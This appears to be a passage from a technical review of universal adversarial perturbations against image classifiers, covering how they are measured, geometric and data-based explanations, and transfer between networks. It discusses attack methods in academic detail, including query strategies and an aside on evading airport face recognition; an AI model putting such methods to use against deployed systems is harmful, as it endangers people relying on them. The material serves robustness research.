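The singular value is a poor guide to the fooling rate. In both networks, the layer with the smallest value gave the most effective perturbation. A large disturbance in one layer may have little effect on the final label, and layers differ in the number and scale of their outputs. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough correspondence across whole networks, with ResNet-50 lowest on both measures. But VGG-16 has a higher singular value than VGG-19 in every row of the table, while VGG-19 has the highest fooling rate.

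Internal responses are also useful for text, where an attacker replaces words and there is no pixel pattern to compare. *Subspace Defense* (2024) subtracts a model's features for the adversarial version of a sentence from its features for the original, then stacks the differences for many sentences. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the singular values of these differences fell faster than those of the adversarial sentences' features. However, the singular values of the original sentences' features also fell quickly. Low dimension is thus common among the features of a trained classifier, and comparing the differences with random vectors would exaggerate how unusual they are.

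### Correlation between outputs

Zhang and colleagues used the Pearson correlation coefficient to compare VGG-19's class scores for photographs and perturbations. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. To check the method, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs. In 96% of those cases, the photograph with the matching label was also the one whose scores correlated more closely with the scores for the sum.

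When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to a photograph, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the scores for the noisy photograph still had a correlation of 0.91 with the original scores. The correlation was close to 0 when photographs were combined with a targeted universal perturbation, so the photographs had much less influence on the scores.

This measure shows which of two inputs determines the output. A perturbation that dominates one photograph will probably dominate others, but only tests on those photographs can confirm that. A weak correlation is harder to interpret because perturbations made for different images might still be related when each shows a weak correlation. The correlation is weak because each perturbation works in combination with its own image, and it would not reveal a relationship between the perturbations.

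### Controls

Each of these measures needs a comparison with perturbations of the same size that contain no information about shared weaknesses, usually random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the average ImageNet picture and the sum of perturbations computed separately for many images. Both had far lower fooling rates than a universal perturbation of comparable length optimised over many images.

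Simple wave patterns are a harder baseline for a universal perturbation to beat than noise. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) added a single Fourier wave, a regular pattern of stripes, to every picture. This changed around 40% of predictions at a perturbation size of 10/255 and 70% at 20/255 on various architectures. They suggest that some of the shared weakness comes from the structure of convolutional networks. They had searched for frequencies that worked well, however, so the waves were a tuned baseline. A universal perturbation that beats noise but not the best wave may depend little on what the particular network has learned.

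Testing on held-out inputs shows whether a perturbation works beyond the images it was fitted to. The choice of held-out inputs also matters, because a weakness shared within a class is weaker evidence than one shared across classes. Khrulkov and Oseledets reached a 56% fooling rate on VGG-19 with a perturbation computed from only 16 images. Those images came from at most 16 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which make up 1.6% of the validation set, so nearly all the fooled images belonged to classes not used to compute the perturbation. An average fooling rate can still hide large differences between classes. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that universal perturbations don't affect all classes equally, and that some attacks deliberately fool a model only on chosen classes.

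In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) examined how perturbations change with the number and variety of images they must work on. They made perturbations aimed at particular classes, added them to images, and relabelled each image with its target class. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered ones. The network could do well only if the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target classes. With ten classes, its accuracy was 74.5% when each perturbation had to work on one image, 34.3% for 16 images and 19.1% for 256. Accuracy was similar whether the images came from a single class (23.9%) or from random classes (23.2%). Perturbations that work on many images thus seem to use different patterns from those made for one image. This is a reason for caution with N, which contains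 only directions that work best for single images.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe counting misclassified pictures rather than changed labels. This can inflate the results, because the count includes pictures that the model already got wrong. For a model with a 30% error rate, the measured success rate would start at 30% before any attack. Targeted attacks have the same problem with pictures that already belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of a balanced ten-class set. Park and colleagues leave these pictures out when they compare how well perturbations transfer between models.

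Finally, researchers need to check which wrong labels the model gives. If it labels nearly every picture "brain coral", the perturbation may contain a strong pattern for that one class, and its high fooling rate is not evidence that the model has many other shared weaknesses. Researchers can test for those with perturbations aimed at several different classes.

### Sharing without a universal perturbation

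Park and colleagues point out that there is no natural cutoff for the fooling rate above which a perturbation counts as universal. But if the rate on held-out inputs is high, and well above that of random noise, this is enough evidence that the inputs share a weakness useful to an attacker, because the attacker's first query will usually succeed.

Inputs can share a weakness even when no single perturbation works on all of them. For the linear classifier with two equally common classes, no single perturbation works on more than half the inputs, but an attacker who knows the direction can try adding it and then subtracting it. If the perturbation budget is large enough, this succeeds on every input within two queries. As another example, suppose the shortest way across the boundary is always along one of three perpendicular directions, and all the images are about equally far from it. A perturbation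 only slightly longer than that distance cannot work in all three directions at once. An attacker who knows the directions can try adding and subtracting each one, which takes at most six queries per image, however many pixels the images have.

An attacker could also use the 100 directions found for CaffeNet to estimate gradients with fewer queries. Testing one direction at a time would take about 100 queries within that subspace, compared with more than 150,000 in the full space of images. The attack's success then depends on how much of each new image's normal lies in the subspace, so counting the queries the attacker saves is the most direct test.

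## Why would a model be weak in the same directions at many inputs?

The measurements show that inputs share weak directions, but not why. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) treats universal perturbations as a sign of systemic vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit whatever the input. Such a vulnerability could come from the shape of the decision boundary, patterns in the training data, or the design of the network. These explanations are compatible, since the data and the design together determine the boundary, but they lead to different predictions about which perturbations should work.

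Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that several older explanations of adversarial examples, such as overfitting and the large number of input dimensions, do not easily account for universal perturbations. Overfitting or high dimensionality may explain why a small change fools a model on one image, but not why the same change works on others.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w has one weight per pixel, and chooses the label by the sign of the score. Adding t·w to an image changes the score by t‖w‖², so the shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero is

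r(x) = −(f(x)/‖w‖²) w.

Only the length and sign of r(x) depend on the image, because the decision boundary is flat and has the same normal vector, w/‖w‖, everywhere. An attacker who finds this vector at one input therefore knows it for every other input.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are weak for much the same reason. In Tsuzuku and Sato's summary, modern networks behave like linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations line up with the weights, and different models learn similar functions. The first two points would explain why perturbations transfer across inputs, and the third would explain why they transfer across models.

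However, a deep network is only roughly linear, and Zhang and colleagues list evidence against the hypothesis. Some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and less linear classifiers have not been more robust. A better theory has to allow the normal vector to change from image to image.

### Flat boundaries with related normals

In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the normals do not have to be identical. It is enough that they lie close to a subspace with few dimensions. To keep the formulas simple, the theorem measures length in units of the distance to the boundary and assumes that this distance is 1 for every input, so r(x) is itself a normal vector of length 1. It has two conditions:

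- There is an m-dimensional subspace S that contains most of every normal. The part of r(x) that lies in S has a length of at least 1 − ξ. (Here ξ measures how far the normals stick out of S, and is not the perturbation budget.)
- The boundary is locally flat. For any v no longer than ρ, if |r(x)·v| ≥ 1, then x + v or x − v gets a different label from x.

If both conditions hold with ρ = √(em)/(δ(1 − ξ)), where e ≈ 2.718, then there is a single vector v of length at most ρ such that, for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, either adding or subtracting v changes the label.

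The proof never constructs this v. It shows that a random vector from S is good enough on average:

1. Draw v at random from all vectors of length ρ in S.
2. Take any input x. The vector succeeds if its component along r(x) is at least 1 in either direction. Only the part of r(x) inside S matters, so it suffices that a random unit vector in S has a component of at least 1/(ρ(1− ξ)) = δ/√(em) along that part.
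3. In m dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√m along any fixed direction. The chance that the component is smaller than δ/√(em) is at most δ.
4. Each input therefore changes label with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Averaged over all choices of v, the share of inputs that change label is also at least 1 − δ, and at least one v must do as well as the average.

For example, take a linear classifier with ten classes whose inputs are images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 dimensions. Its normals lie exactly in a space of nine dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes. With m = 9, ξ = 0 and δ = 0.5, the bound is √(9e)/0.5, or about 10. So there is a direction in which a perturbation about ten times as long as the shortest one for a single input fools the classifier on half of all inputs. Random noise from the full space must have a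 length of about √150,528, or 388, before its typical component along a normal reaches 1.

The bound is also loose. In nine dimensions, a random vector of length 4.1 has a component of at least 1 along a given normal half the time. In the full space, it would need a length of about 575.

#### Does the theorem explain deep networks?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think the theorem explains only part of the weakness of deep networks. The normals of these networks lie near a subspace, but its dimension m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the bound grows with √m. For ImageNet, even m = 999 gives a bound of about 350 for a fooling rate of 85%. The perturbation that reached this rate on CaffeNet was only about 40 times as long as the shortest perturbation for a typical image, and the attacker did not have to choose its sign for each image.

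A large upper bound doesn't prove that flat boundaries are the wrong model, since the theorem describes random vectors from S and an attacker can choose a better one. On CaffeNet, random vectors from the span of 100 normal directions fooled 38% of images, close to the 40% expected from a simple calculation that assumes flat boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had attributed the gap between this 38% and their algorithm's 85% to the algorithm's choice of a specific direction within the subspace, which doesn't require the boundaries to be curved.

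Researchers have also applied the idea of a shared gradient direction outside images. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) is about networks that recover a message from a noisy radio or cable signal. One of its attacks computes a gradient for each of many received signals, averaging over added noise to smooth it. The attack then derives a universal direction in closed form from the second-moment matrix of these gradients. This matrix keeps the average gradient, which Dohmatob and colleagues' measure removes.

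### Boundaries that bend towards the inputs

A perturbation can also cross a boundary without moving along the normal. A person facing a straight wall never reaches it by walking sideways, but if the wall curves around them, they will reach it by walking sideways in either direction. The 2017 analysis calls a boundary that bends towards the input like this positively curved. If the boundary bends this way along the same sideways directions at many inputs, those directions are shared weaknesses, even if the normals have nothing in common.

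The second theorem describes the boundary near x by a quadratic equation. Let z = x + r(x) be the nearest boundary point, and F the difference between the scores of the two classes that meet there. The boundary consists of the points x + v for which

(v − r)ᵀH(v − r) + α rᵀ(v − r) = 0.

H is the Hessian of F at z, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends, and α is the length of F's gradient at z divided by the length of r. The theorem again sets the distance to the boundary to 1, and its conditions are as follows:

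- For any v no longer than ρ, the label changes whenever the left-hand side is at least zero. (The paper prints "≤ 0" in this condition, but its proof uses "≥ 0".)
- There is an m-dimensional subspace S in which most directions are positively curved. For a random v in S, the probability is at least 1 − β that uᵀHu/α ≥ κ‖u‖² for every u in the plane spanned by r(x) and v. The number κ > 0 is the minimum curvature.

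There is then a universal perturbation of length at most

ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of inputs. The attacker always adds it and never has to try the opposite sign.

The term 1/√κ is roughly the distance to the boundary when moving perpendicular to r. For a perpendicular perturbation of length s, the left-hand side of the boundary equation, divided by α, is at least κ(s² + 1) − 1. With κ = 0.01, this becomes positive at s of about 10. The other term allows for the fact that a random vector from S may point slightly away from the boundary. It shrinks as m grows, because a random vector in a larger subspace is more likely to be nearly perpendicular to any given normal. With κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound falls from about 34 at m = 100 to about 18 at m = 1,000. In the flat theorem, by contrast, more dimensions make the bound worse.

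#### Evidence for the curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a subspace in LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the Hessians at the boundary points of 100 training images, keeping only the curvature along the boundary. The leading eigenvectors of the average are the directions in which the boundary bends most towards these images. They then measured the curvature at 1,000 validation images in random directions from the subspace these eigenvectors span. The average curvature was clearly positive as long as the subspace was small enough.

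Random vectors from this subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of unseen images, more than random vectors from the subspace of normals did. The vectors from this subspace were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. The original algorithm reached a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. The difference between the two subspaces is better evidence for curvature than the gap on CaffeNet, because here the researchers sampled both subspaces at random, so careful optimisation cannot explain it.

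In plotted slices of the boundary for LeNet and CaffeNet, the boundary bent strongly towards the images along universal perturbations from the original algorithm, which does not use curvature, but was nearly flat along random directions. Curvature also explains why one network has so many different universal perturbations, because random vectors from the curved subspace pointed in very different directions, with normalised inner products below 0.1.

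The experiments do not fully establish the theorem's conditions. They show that the curvature is positive on average, but the theorem requires a minimum curvature in almost every sampled plane, including along the normal itself. The direct comparison of the two subspaces also used a small network and small images. Tsuzuku and Sato say the Hessian method is too slow for large inputs.

### Predictive but fragile features

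The geometric theorems assume a boundary of a certain shape but don't explain why training would produce one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the cause in the data. They claim that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Training rewards a network for accuracy, so the network uses these patterns along with the ones people notice.

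They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted perturbation v of each input:

E[min over v of y·f(x + v)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature.

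Ilyas and colleagues also study a simple case in which such features produce one weak direction for all inputs. Two classes follow bell-shaped distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so it is linear and its normal points along Σ⁻¹μ everywhere. Suppose x consists of two independent measurements. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second measurement is more reliable, and the classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first. The classifier is right about 99% of the time, but subtracting 0.2 from the second measurement of every member of the positive class cuts accuracy on that class to about 9%. All inputs share this weak direction because the second measurement is informative for all of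 them.

In a deep network, features are complicated functions of the pixels, so changing the same feature in two pictures may require different pixel changes. The theory therefore predicts a shared mechanism, but not necessarily a universal perturbation.

#### Training on perturbed pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on perturbed pictures labelled with their target classes, then tested it on unaltered pictures. To a person, almost every training picture looks mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Park and colleagues later repeated this relabelling experiment with universal perturbations.

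| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If all dogs carry the label "cat", the network learns the wrong answer from a dog's visible shape. The network still did far better than chance on normal pictures, so it must have learned from the perturbations. A small part of the second row's result may come from robust features, since a perturbation can change these slightly too.

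In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was accurate and fairly robust. This supports their view that the weakness depends on the data, not only on the training method. They do not claim that this explains every adversarial example, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of some that do not use non-robust features.

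#### Do universal perturbations use these features?

Ilyas and colleagues made a separate perturbation for each picture. In the version by Park and colleagues, the new network learned far less from universal perturbations than from ordinary ones, although it still did better than the 10% expected from guessing. Universal perturbations thus contain some of the predictive signal, but much less than ordinary ones. They also transferred less well to other models, as one would expect if they relied less on features that every network learns from the data.

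Universal perturbations resemble their target class more than ordinary ones do. When Park and colleagues magnified them, they could make out dog and cat heads, birds, and the outlines of cars. They also cut 64 random patches of 80 × 80 pixels from a perturbation and tested each one separately. The patches that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target class. Surprisingly, a new network learned little from these perturbations. A pattern that both a person and one trained network recognise as a bird is apparently not enough to train another network to recognise birds in photographs.

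The feature theory, then, has its strongest evidence for ordinary adversarial examples. For universal perturbations, it explains only part of the effect.

### Perturbations that dominate the picture

Zhang and colleagues found that a photograph acts like background noise relative to a universal perturbation added to it. They therefore attribute the perturbation's effect to the strength of its pattern rather than to how well that pattern predicts labels in real data.

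If photographs are only background, an attacker should be able to compute a targeted universal perturbation from almost any photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three unrelated collections, COCO and Pascal VOC (everyday objects) and Places365 (scenes). Perturbations computed from ImageNet made GoogLeNet assign the target label to 59.9% of ImageNet test pictures, averaged over eight target classes. Perturbations computed from the other collections achieved 59.8%, 58.9% and 60.0%. The differences were somewhat larger on some other networks, but still modest.

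The background matters to some extent, because plain white images and random noise worked less well than photographs. A perturbation probably has to be trained to overcome the kinds of edges and textures that photographs contain. The dominance was also weaker for untargeted perturbations.

This theory explains dominant labels better than the others do. A strong "brain coral" pattern should produce the label "brain coral" on most backgrounds, and also with no photograph at all, as Ye and colleagues found. But the theory doesn't explain why a network would respond so strongly to a faint pattern. Jetley, Lord and Torr proposed a link to geometry in 2018. According to Zhang and colleagues, they argued that universal perturbations use directions of high curvature to act like features. Park and colleagues say the same work also found that patterns meaningless to people could cause errors, yet were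 essential for correct classification.

### Directions built in by the architecture

A network's design can make it sensitive to certain patterns before it has seen any data. Tsuzuku and Sato derive one such sensitivity for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. If the input is a regular wave of stripes and the image wraps around at its edges, the output is a wave of the same frequency, only stronger or weaker. The same holds for a stack of such layers, as long as they are linear and do not reduce the image's size. The input pattern that the stack amplifies most can therefore always be a single wave, and training only determines its frequency.

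Because the stack is linear, adding a given wave changes the output by the same amount for every picture, which makes the wave a natural universal perturbation. The result also holds with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, and with connections that skip layers. If a layer reduces the picture's size by averaging or by skipping positions, the most amplified pattern is a combination of a few waves. The proof does not cover the nonlinear steps in real networks, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested those by experiment.

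On CIFAR-10, the best single wave, with a budget of 10/255, changed 51% to 82% of the labels predicted by four convolutional networks. Random noise changed 5% to 8%. Altering a single pixel by the full brightness range had almost no effect. The strongest evidence that the network's design matters is that multilayer perceptrons, in most cases, had no frequencies at which they were especially weak. These networks have no convolutions and connect every pixel to every unit in the next layer.

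On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, however, the best wave changed fewer than 1% of labels on three of the four convolutional networks, even with a budget of 30/255. One network trained on photographs of house numbers was unaffected. LeNet and DenseNet were generally harder to fool than the other two, which Tsuzuku and Sato attribute to max-pooling, a nonlinear step that keeps only the largest value in each small area.

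Waves also don't account for all of the weakness on ImageNet. At 10/255, a single wave changed around 40% of the labels. At the same size, the best of the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published changed 46% to 65% across four networks, even though these perturbations were computed on other trained networks.

#### Preferred directions before training

In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) studied a more general bias. They created two classes of small grey images that differ in only one direction, v, with random noise in all the others. A straight boundary perpendicular to v separates the classes perfectly, but convolutional networks that fitted the training images almost perfectly did well on new images only for some choices of v. Logistic regression, a far simpler method, did better than DenseNet.

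Pooling, which shrinks a picture inside the network by combining neighbouring values, was a major cause of the networks' uneven performance across frequencies. It folds several frequencies into one, so a useful signal at one frequency mixes with noise from the others. It can also weaken some frequencies, which makes them slower to learn. With all pooling layers removed, the networks did about equally well at different frequencies.

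An architecture's neural anisotropy directions are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the network is biased toward separating data along them. One can estimate them by giving a network many sets of random starting weights, computing the gradient g of its output with respect to the input for each set, and finding the leading eigenvectors of the average of ggᵀ. This resembles the analysis of CaffeNet's normals, but it averages over untrained networks instead of images and needs no training data.

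Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that these preferences still matter after training. In one, the researchers added an artificial signal to every training picture that revealed its label. A ResNet-18 learned little else when the signal lay along the most preferred directions, and so did badly on normal test pictures, but it almost ignored the signal when it lay along the least preferred ones. In the other, they reversed the order of the directions in every picture, so that information from the most preferred direction moved to the least preferred one, and so on. This loses no information, and the networks still fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, but their accuracy on test pictures fell considerably.

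If a network prefers to separate classes along a few directions, its normals at many inputs should lie near those directions. That would explain the low-dimensional subspace that the flat theorem assumes. But the experiments measure what networks learn, not what fools them. The researchers mention that an attacker might exploit these directions, but only as a possible misuse.

Later work examines whether these preferences last through training. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) proposes the "geometric invariance hypothesis", that training changes a network's response to its input mainly along directions to which the architecture was already sensitive at the start, and leaves the response in other directions as it was. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) extends the study of preferred directions to models that generate images, and notes that no unified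 theory exists for them yet.

#### The role of data and training

A model's weak directions depend on its dataset and training method as well as its architecture. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) measures how sensitive a model is to each frequency by applying a Fourier transform to its input gradient. The sensitive frequencies varied with all three factors, and adding a term to the training objective could change them.

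Researchers disagree about which frequencies matter. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of universal perturbations to networks being highly sensitive to high frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato found that ImageNet networks were fairly robust to high frequencies and most sensitive to low and middle ones. They also found that the pattern differed between datasets and architectures, which may help to explain the disagreement. A single claim about high-frequency weaknesses is therefore unlikely to hold for all image models.

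### Telling the explanations apart

A simple test would be to subtract a universal perturbation from the same images instead of adding it. With two classes and a flat boundary, if adding the perturbation changes an image's label, subtracting it moves the image away from the boundary. If the boundary curves around the image, both adding and subtracting should change the label. Both should also work if the perturbation is a wave, because reversing its sign only shifts the stripes by half a wavelength. If the perturbation works because it contains a bird-like pattern, the reversed version may still cause errors, but there is no reason to expect the label "bird". The test is less clear with many classes, because an image that moves away from one boundary may cross another.

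Park and colleagues found further evidence by shifting perturbations sideways. Ordinary targeted perturbations fell to a 10% success rate, the same as guessing, when shifted by more than eight pixels, but universal perturbations kept part of their effect. This fits both a repeated texture and a recognisable pattern that the network can detect anywhere in the picture. It is harder to explain by correlated normals alone, because the flat theorem gives no reason why a shifted copy of a weak direction should also be weak.

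## Do the weaknesses belong to the trained model, the architecture or the data?

A universal perturbation may exploit a network's particular weights, its design, or patterns in the pictures it learned from. To find out which, a researcher can test the same perturbation on new inputs to four networks:

1. The network it came from. If it works here, the inputs share a weakness, but that weakness may belong to this one set of weights.
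2. A copy with the same design and training data but another random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. A perturbation that fails on the copy depended on the first network's weights.
3. A network of another design, trained on the same data. If the perturbation works on retrained copies but fails here, the weakness belongs to the architecture.
4. A network trained on other data. If the perturbation fails only here, the weakness comes from the data.

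### Universal perturbations on other architectures

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the first and third tests. They computed one perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and measured its fooling rate on all six:

| Computed on | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on VGG-F | Tested on CaffeNet | Tested on GoogLeNet | Tested on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
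| VGG-16 | 78% | 73% | 63% | 56% | 57% | 63% |
| VGG-19 | 74% | 78% | 64% | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| VGG-F | 42% | 42% | 94% | 72% | 48% | 47% |
| CaffeNet | 40% | 40% | 74% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% | 40% | 46% | 44% | 79% | 46% |
| ResNet-152 | 47% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 84% |

The perturbations fooled the networks they were computed for on 78% to 94% of images, and other networks on 39% to 74%. The four highest rates on other networks came from two pairs of similar designs. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and VGG-F, despite its name, is a small eight-layer network much like CaffeNet.

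This suggests that architecture matters, but the researchers had no retrained copies of the networks for comparison. The perturbation from VGG-16 was five percentage points less effective on VGG-19. If the drop would have been the same on a retrained VGG-16, the three extra layers of VGG-19 made no difference. All six networks were also trained on ImageNet, so the table provides no evidence for the fourth test.

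Transfer also depends on the perturbation used. The perturbations from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet fooled their own networks at almost the same rate, but fooled the other five at average rates of 62% and 43%, respectively. With only one perturbation per network, it is unclear whether this difference comes from the networks or from which of many possible perturbations the algorithm happened to find.

The lowest rates are close to the 40% that Tsuzuku and Sato reached with a simple striped pattern, so these rates may reflect only a general sensitivity of convolutional networks.

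### Retrained copies

Most studies with retrained copies test each perturbation only on the image it was made for, so they show what two copies have in common on that image.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared a change of seed with a change of design. They made adversarial examples on one Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16. They then tested the successful ones on a second copy, on a version with a different activation function (the nonlinear step after each layer), and on the newer Inception v4:

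| Attack on the first copy | Second copy | Other activation function | Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large gradient step | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Many small steps | 46% | 45% | 33% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 13% | 13% | 9% |

Most of the loss occurred between the two copies. With one large step, 44% of the examples failed on the second copy. The new activation function made no clear further difference, and another 9% failed on Inception v4.

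The attack that fooled the first copy most often, on over 99% of images, transferred worst to the second. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps overfit to one network's weights. The copies also appeared to share more weaknesses when the perturbation budget was larger. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 increased the number of examples that fooled the first copy by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled the second by more than 20%.

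On CIFAR-10, retraining a network from a new initialisation can make far less difference. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that an attack with seven gradient steps and a perturbation budget of 8 cut a network's accuracy from 92.7% to 1.2%. Examples made the same way on a separately initialised copy cut it to 6.6%. Examples transferred between the standard network and a wider version cut accuracy to 1.4% in one direction and 10.9% in the other.

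#### Perturbations that barely cross the boundary

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, found much lower transfer between copies. They used one network to make 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 handwritten digits, then tested them on 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights. The average example fooled 8% of the copies. In a similar test with CIFAR-10 pictures and VGG-19 networks, it fooled 36%.

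Their attack probably accounts for much of the difference. It moves along the decision boundary and produces examples very close to it, so a small shift of the boundary in a retrained copy can stop them from fooling that copy. Two copies might have nearly the same weak directions and still give a low transfer rate in this test. The seven-step attack uses more of its budget, so its examples usually end up further past the boundary.

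Success also depended heavily on the picture. In the CIFAR-10 test, the standard deviation of the examples' success rates was 0.45 overall, but averaged 0.19 among examples made from the same picture. Some pictures are presumably close to the decision boundary in nearly every copy, so part of the transfer between copies may come from pictures that are easy to attack.

Katzir and Elovici then asked whether an attacker could predict which examples would transfer. They made matching sets of examples on two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. Matching examples had the same outcome on the targets 80% of the time, but many of them had fooled no target. With those excluded, agreement fell to 27%. They conclude that transfer is too unpredictable for an attacker who cannot risk a single failure, such as someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition. An attacker who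 can try many inputs needs only a good average success rate.

That average can be stable. *TREND* (2020), a study of how to combine networks into robust ensembles, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from ten seeds. On average, 8,166 adversarial images transferred, with a standard deviation of 104. Seeds may therefore affect which examples transfer much more than how many do.

Adversarial examples can transfer at a high rate to a very different kind of model even if the two models don't share a weakness. Katzir and Elovici also tested their digits on random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees. The examples fooled 74% of the forests, compared with 8% of the retrained networks. A neural network is unlikely to have more in common with a random forest than with its own retrained copies, so the forests may simply have been easy to fool. A test with random noise of the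 same size would have shown whether they were.

#### Directions in retrained networks

Gradients allow a more direct comparison. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* compares two copies of a network trained on handwritten digits. The two copies' gradients at the same image were somewhat correlated, while a single network's gradients at two random images were not noticeably correlated.

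The angles suggest but don't establish that two copies have more in common at one image than one network has at two images. Random pairs of digits usually come from different classes, so their gradients may differ because the labels do. An average angle near 90 degrees also doesn't rule out a shared subspace, since two random directions within the same 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

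In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) tracked the adversarial directions of two fully connected networks as they learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The networks started with different random weights, and before training their adversarial directions at the same test image were almost perpendicular. After one training step, with a different batch of 128 images for each network, the average angle between the directions was below 40 degrees, though neither network was yet doing better than guessing.

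The starting weights were unrelated, so the alignment must come from training, but the networks had not yet learned anything that helped them recognise cats. In a fully connected network, the first update to each first-layer unit is a weighted sum of the pictures in the batch, and photographs have a lot in common whatever they show. BenShmuel found that these updates were correlated within and between the networks, with angles of about 75 degrees, compared with 89 for random vectors.

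Some of the similarity between trained networks may therefore come from the general appearance of the data rather than from patterns that predict the label. The effect was weaker with plain gradient descent than with Adam, a common training method that takes larger early steps. BenShmuel also counted opposite directions as aligned, but an attacker would need to know which of the two to use.

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) argues instead that each retrained network has its own vulnerable spots. Its evidence is a set of plots in which the adversarial examples for different retrained networks are widely scattered. But each plot shows only two randomly chosen input dimensions, and networks that share a weak direction could easily look different in so few dimensions.

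#### A universal perturbation on a retrained copy

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, come closest to running the second test with universal perturbations. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. They then computed a single perturbation to make one or more of the networks misclassify 20 images of one class as another class. The perturbation worked as well or slightly less well on networks that they had not used to compute it. Computing it on seven networks instead of one did not help.

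This suggests that a weakness shared across inputs can survive retraining. But the ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, and the usual budget for these pictures is 8/255, or about 0.03. Even if the researchers measured the budgets on normalised pixel values, which cover a wider range, the smallest was about twice the usual one. A perturbation that large may contain a visible pattern of the target class, which any good classifier would recognise. The test also used pictures from only one class, so it is weak evidence about perturbations that work on most inputs.

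### Perturbations that fool only one network

A network can also have weaknesses that its retrained copies lack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples designed not to transfer. The target was a ResNet-18 f trained on CIFAR-10, and ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, served as a reference group. An ordinary targeted attack repeatedly moves the picture in the direction that reduces f's error L on the wrong label that the attacker wants. Nakkiran's attack moves along

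−( ∇L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of ∇L(fᵢ, x, true label) ).

The first term makes f choose the wrong label, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a new ResNet-18 from outside the group:

| Budget | Attack | Success on f | Success on a new copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Designed not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% |
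| ℓ2, 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Designed not to transfer | 99.3% | 1.7% |

On nearly every picture, f had a weakness that depended on its particular weights, as well as others that it often shared with its copies. Ordinary attacks tend to find the shared ones, though they aren't designed to.

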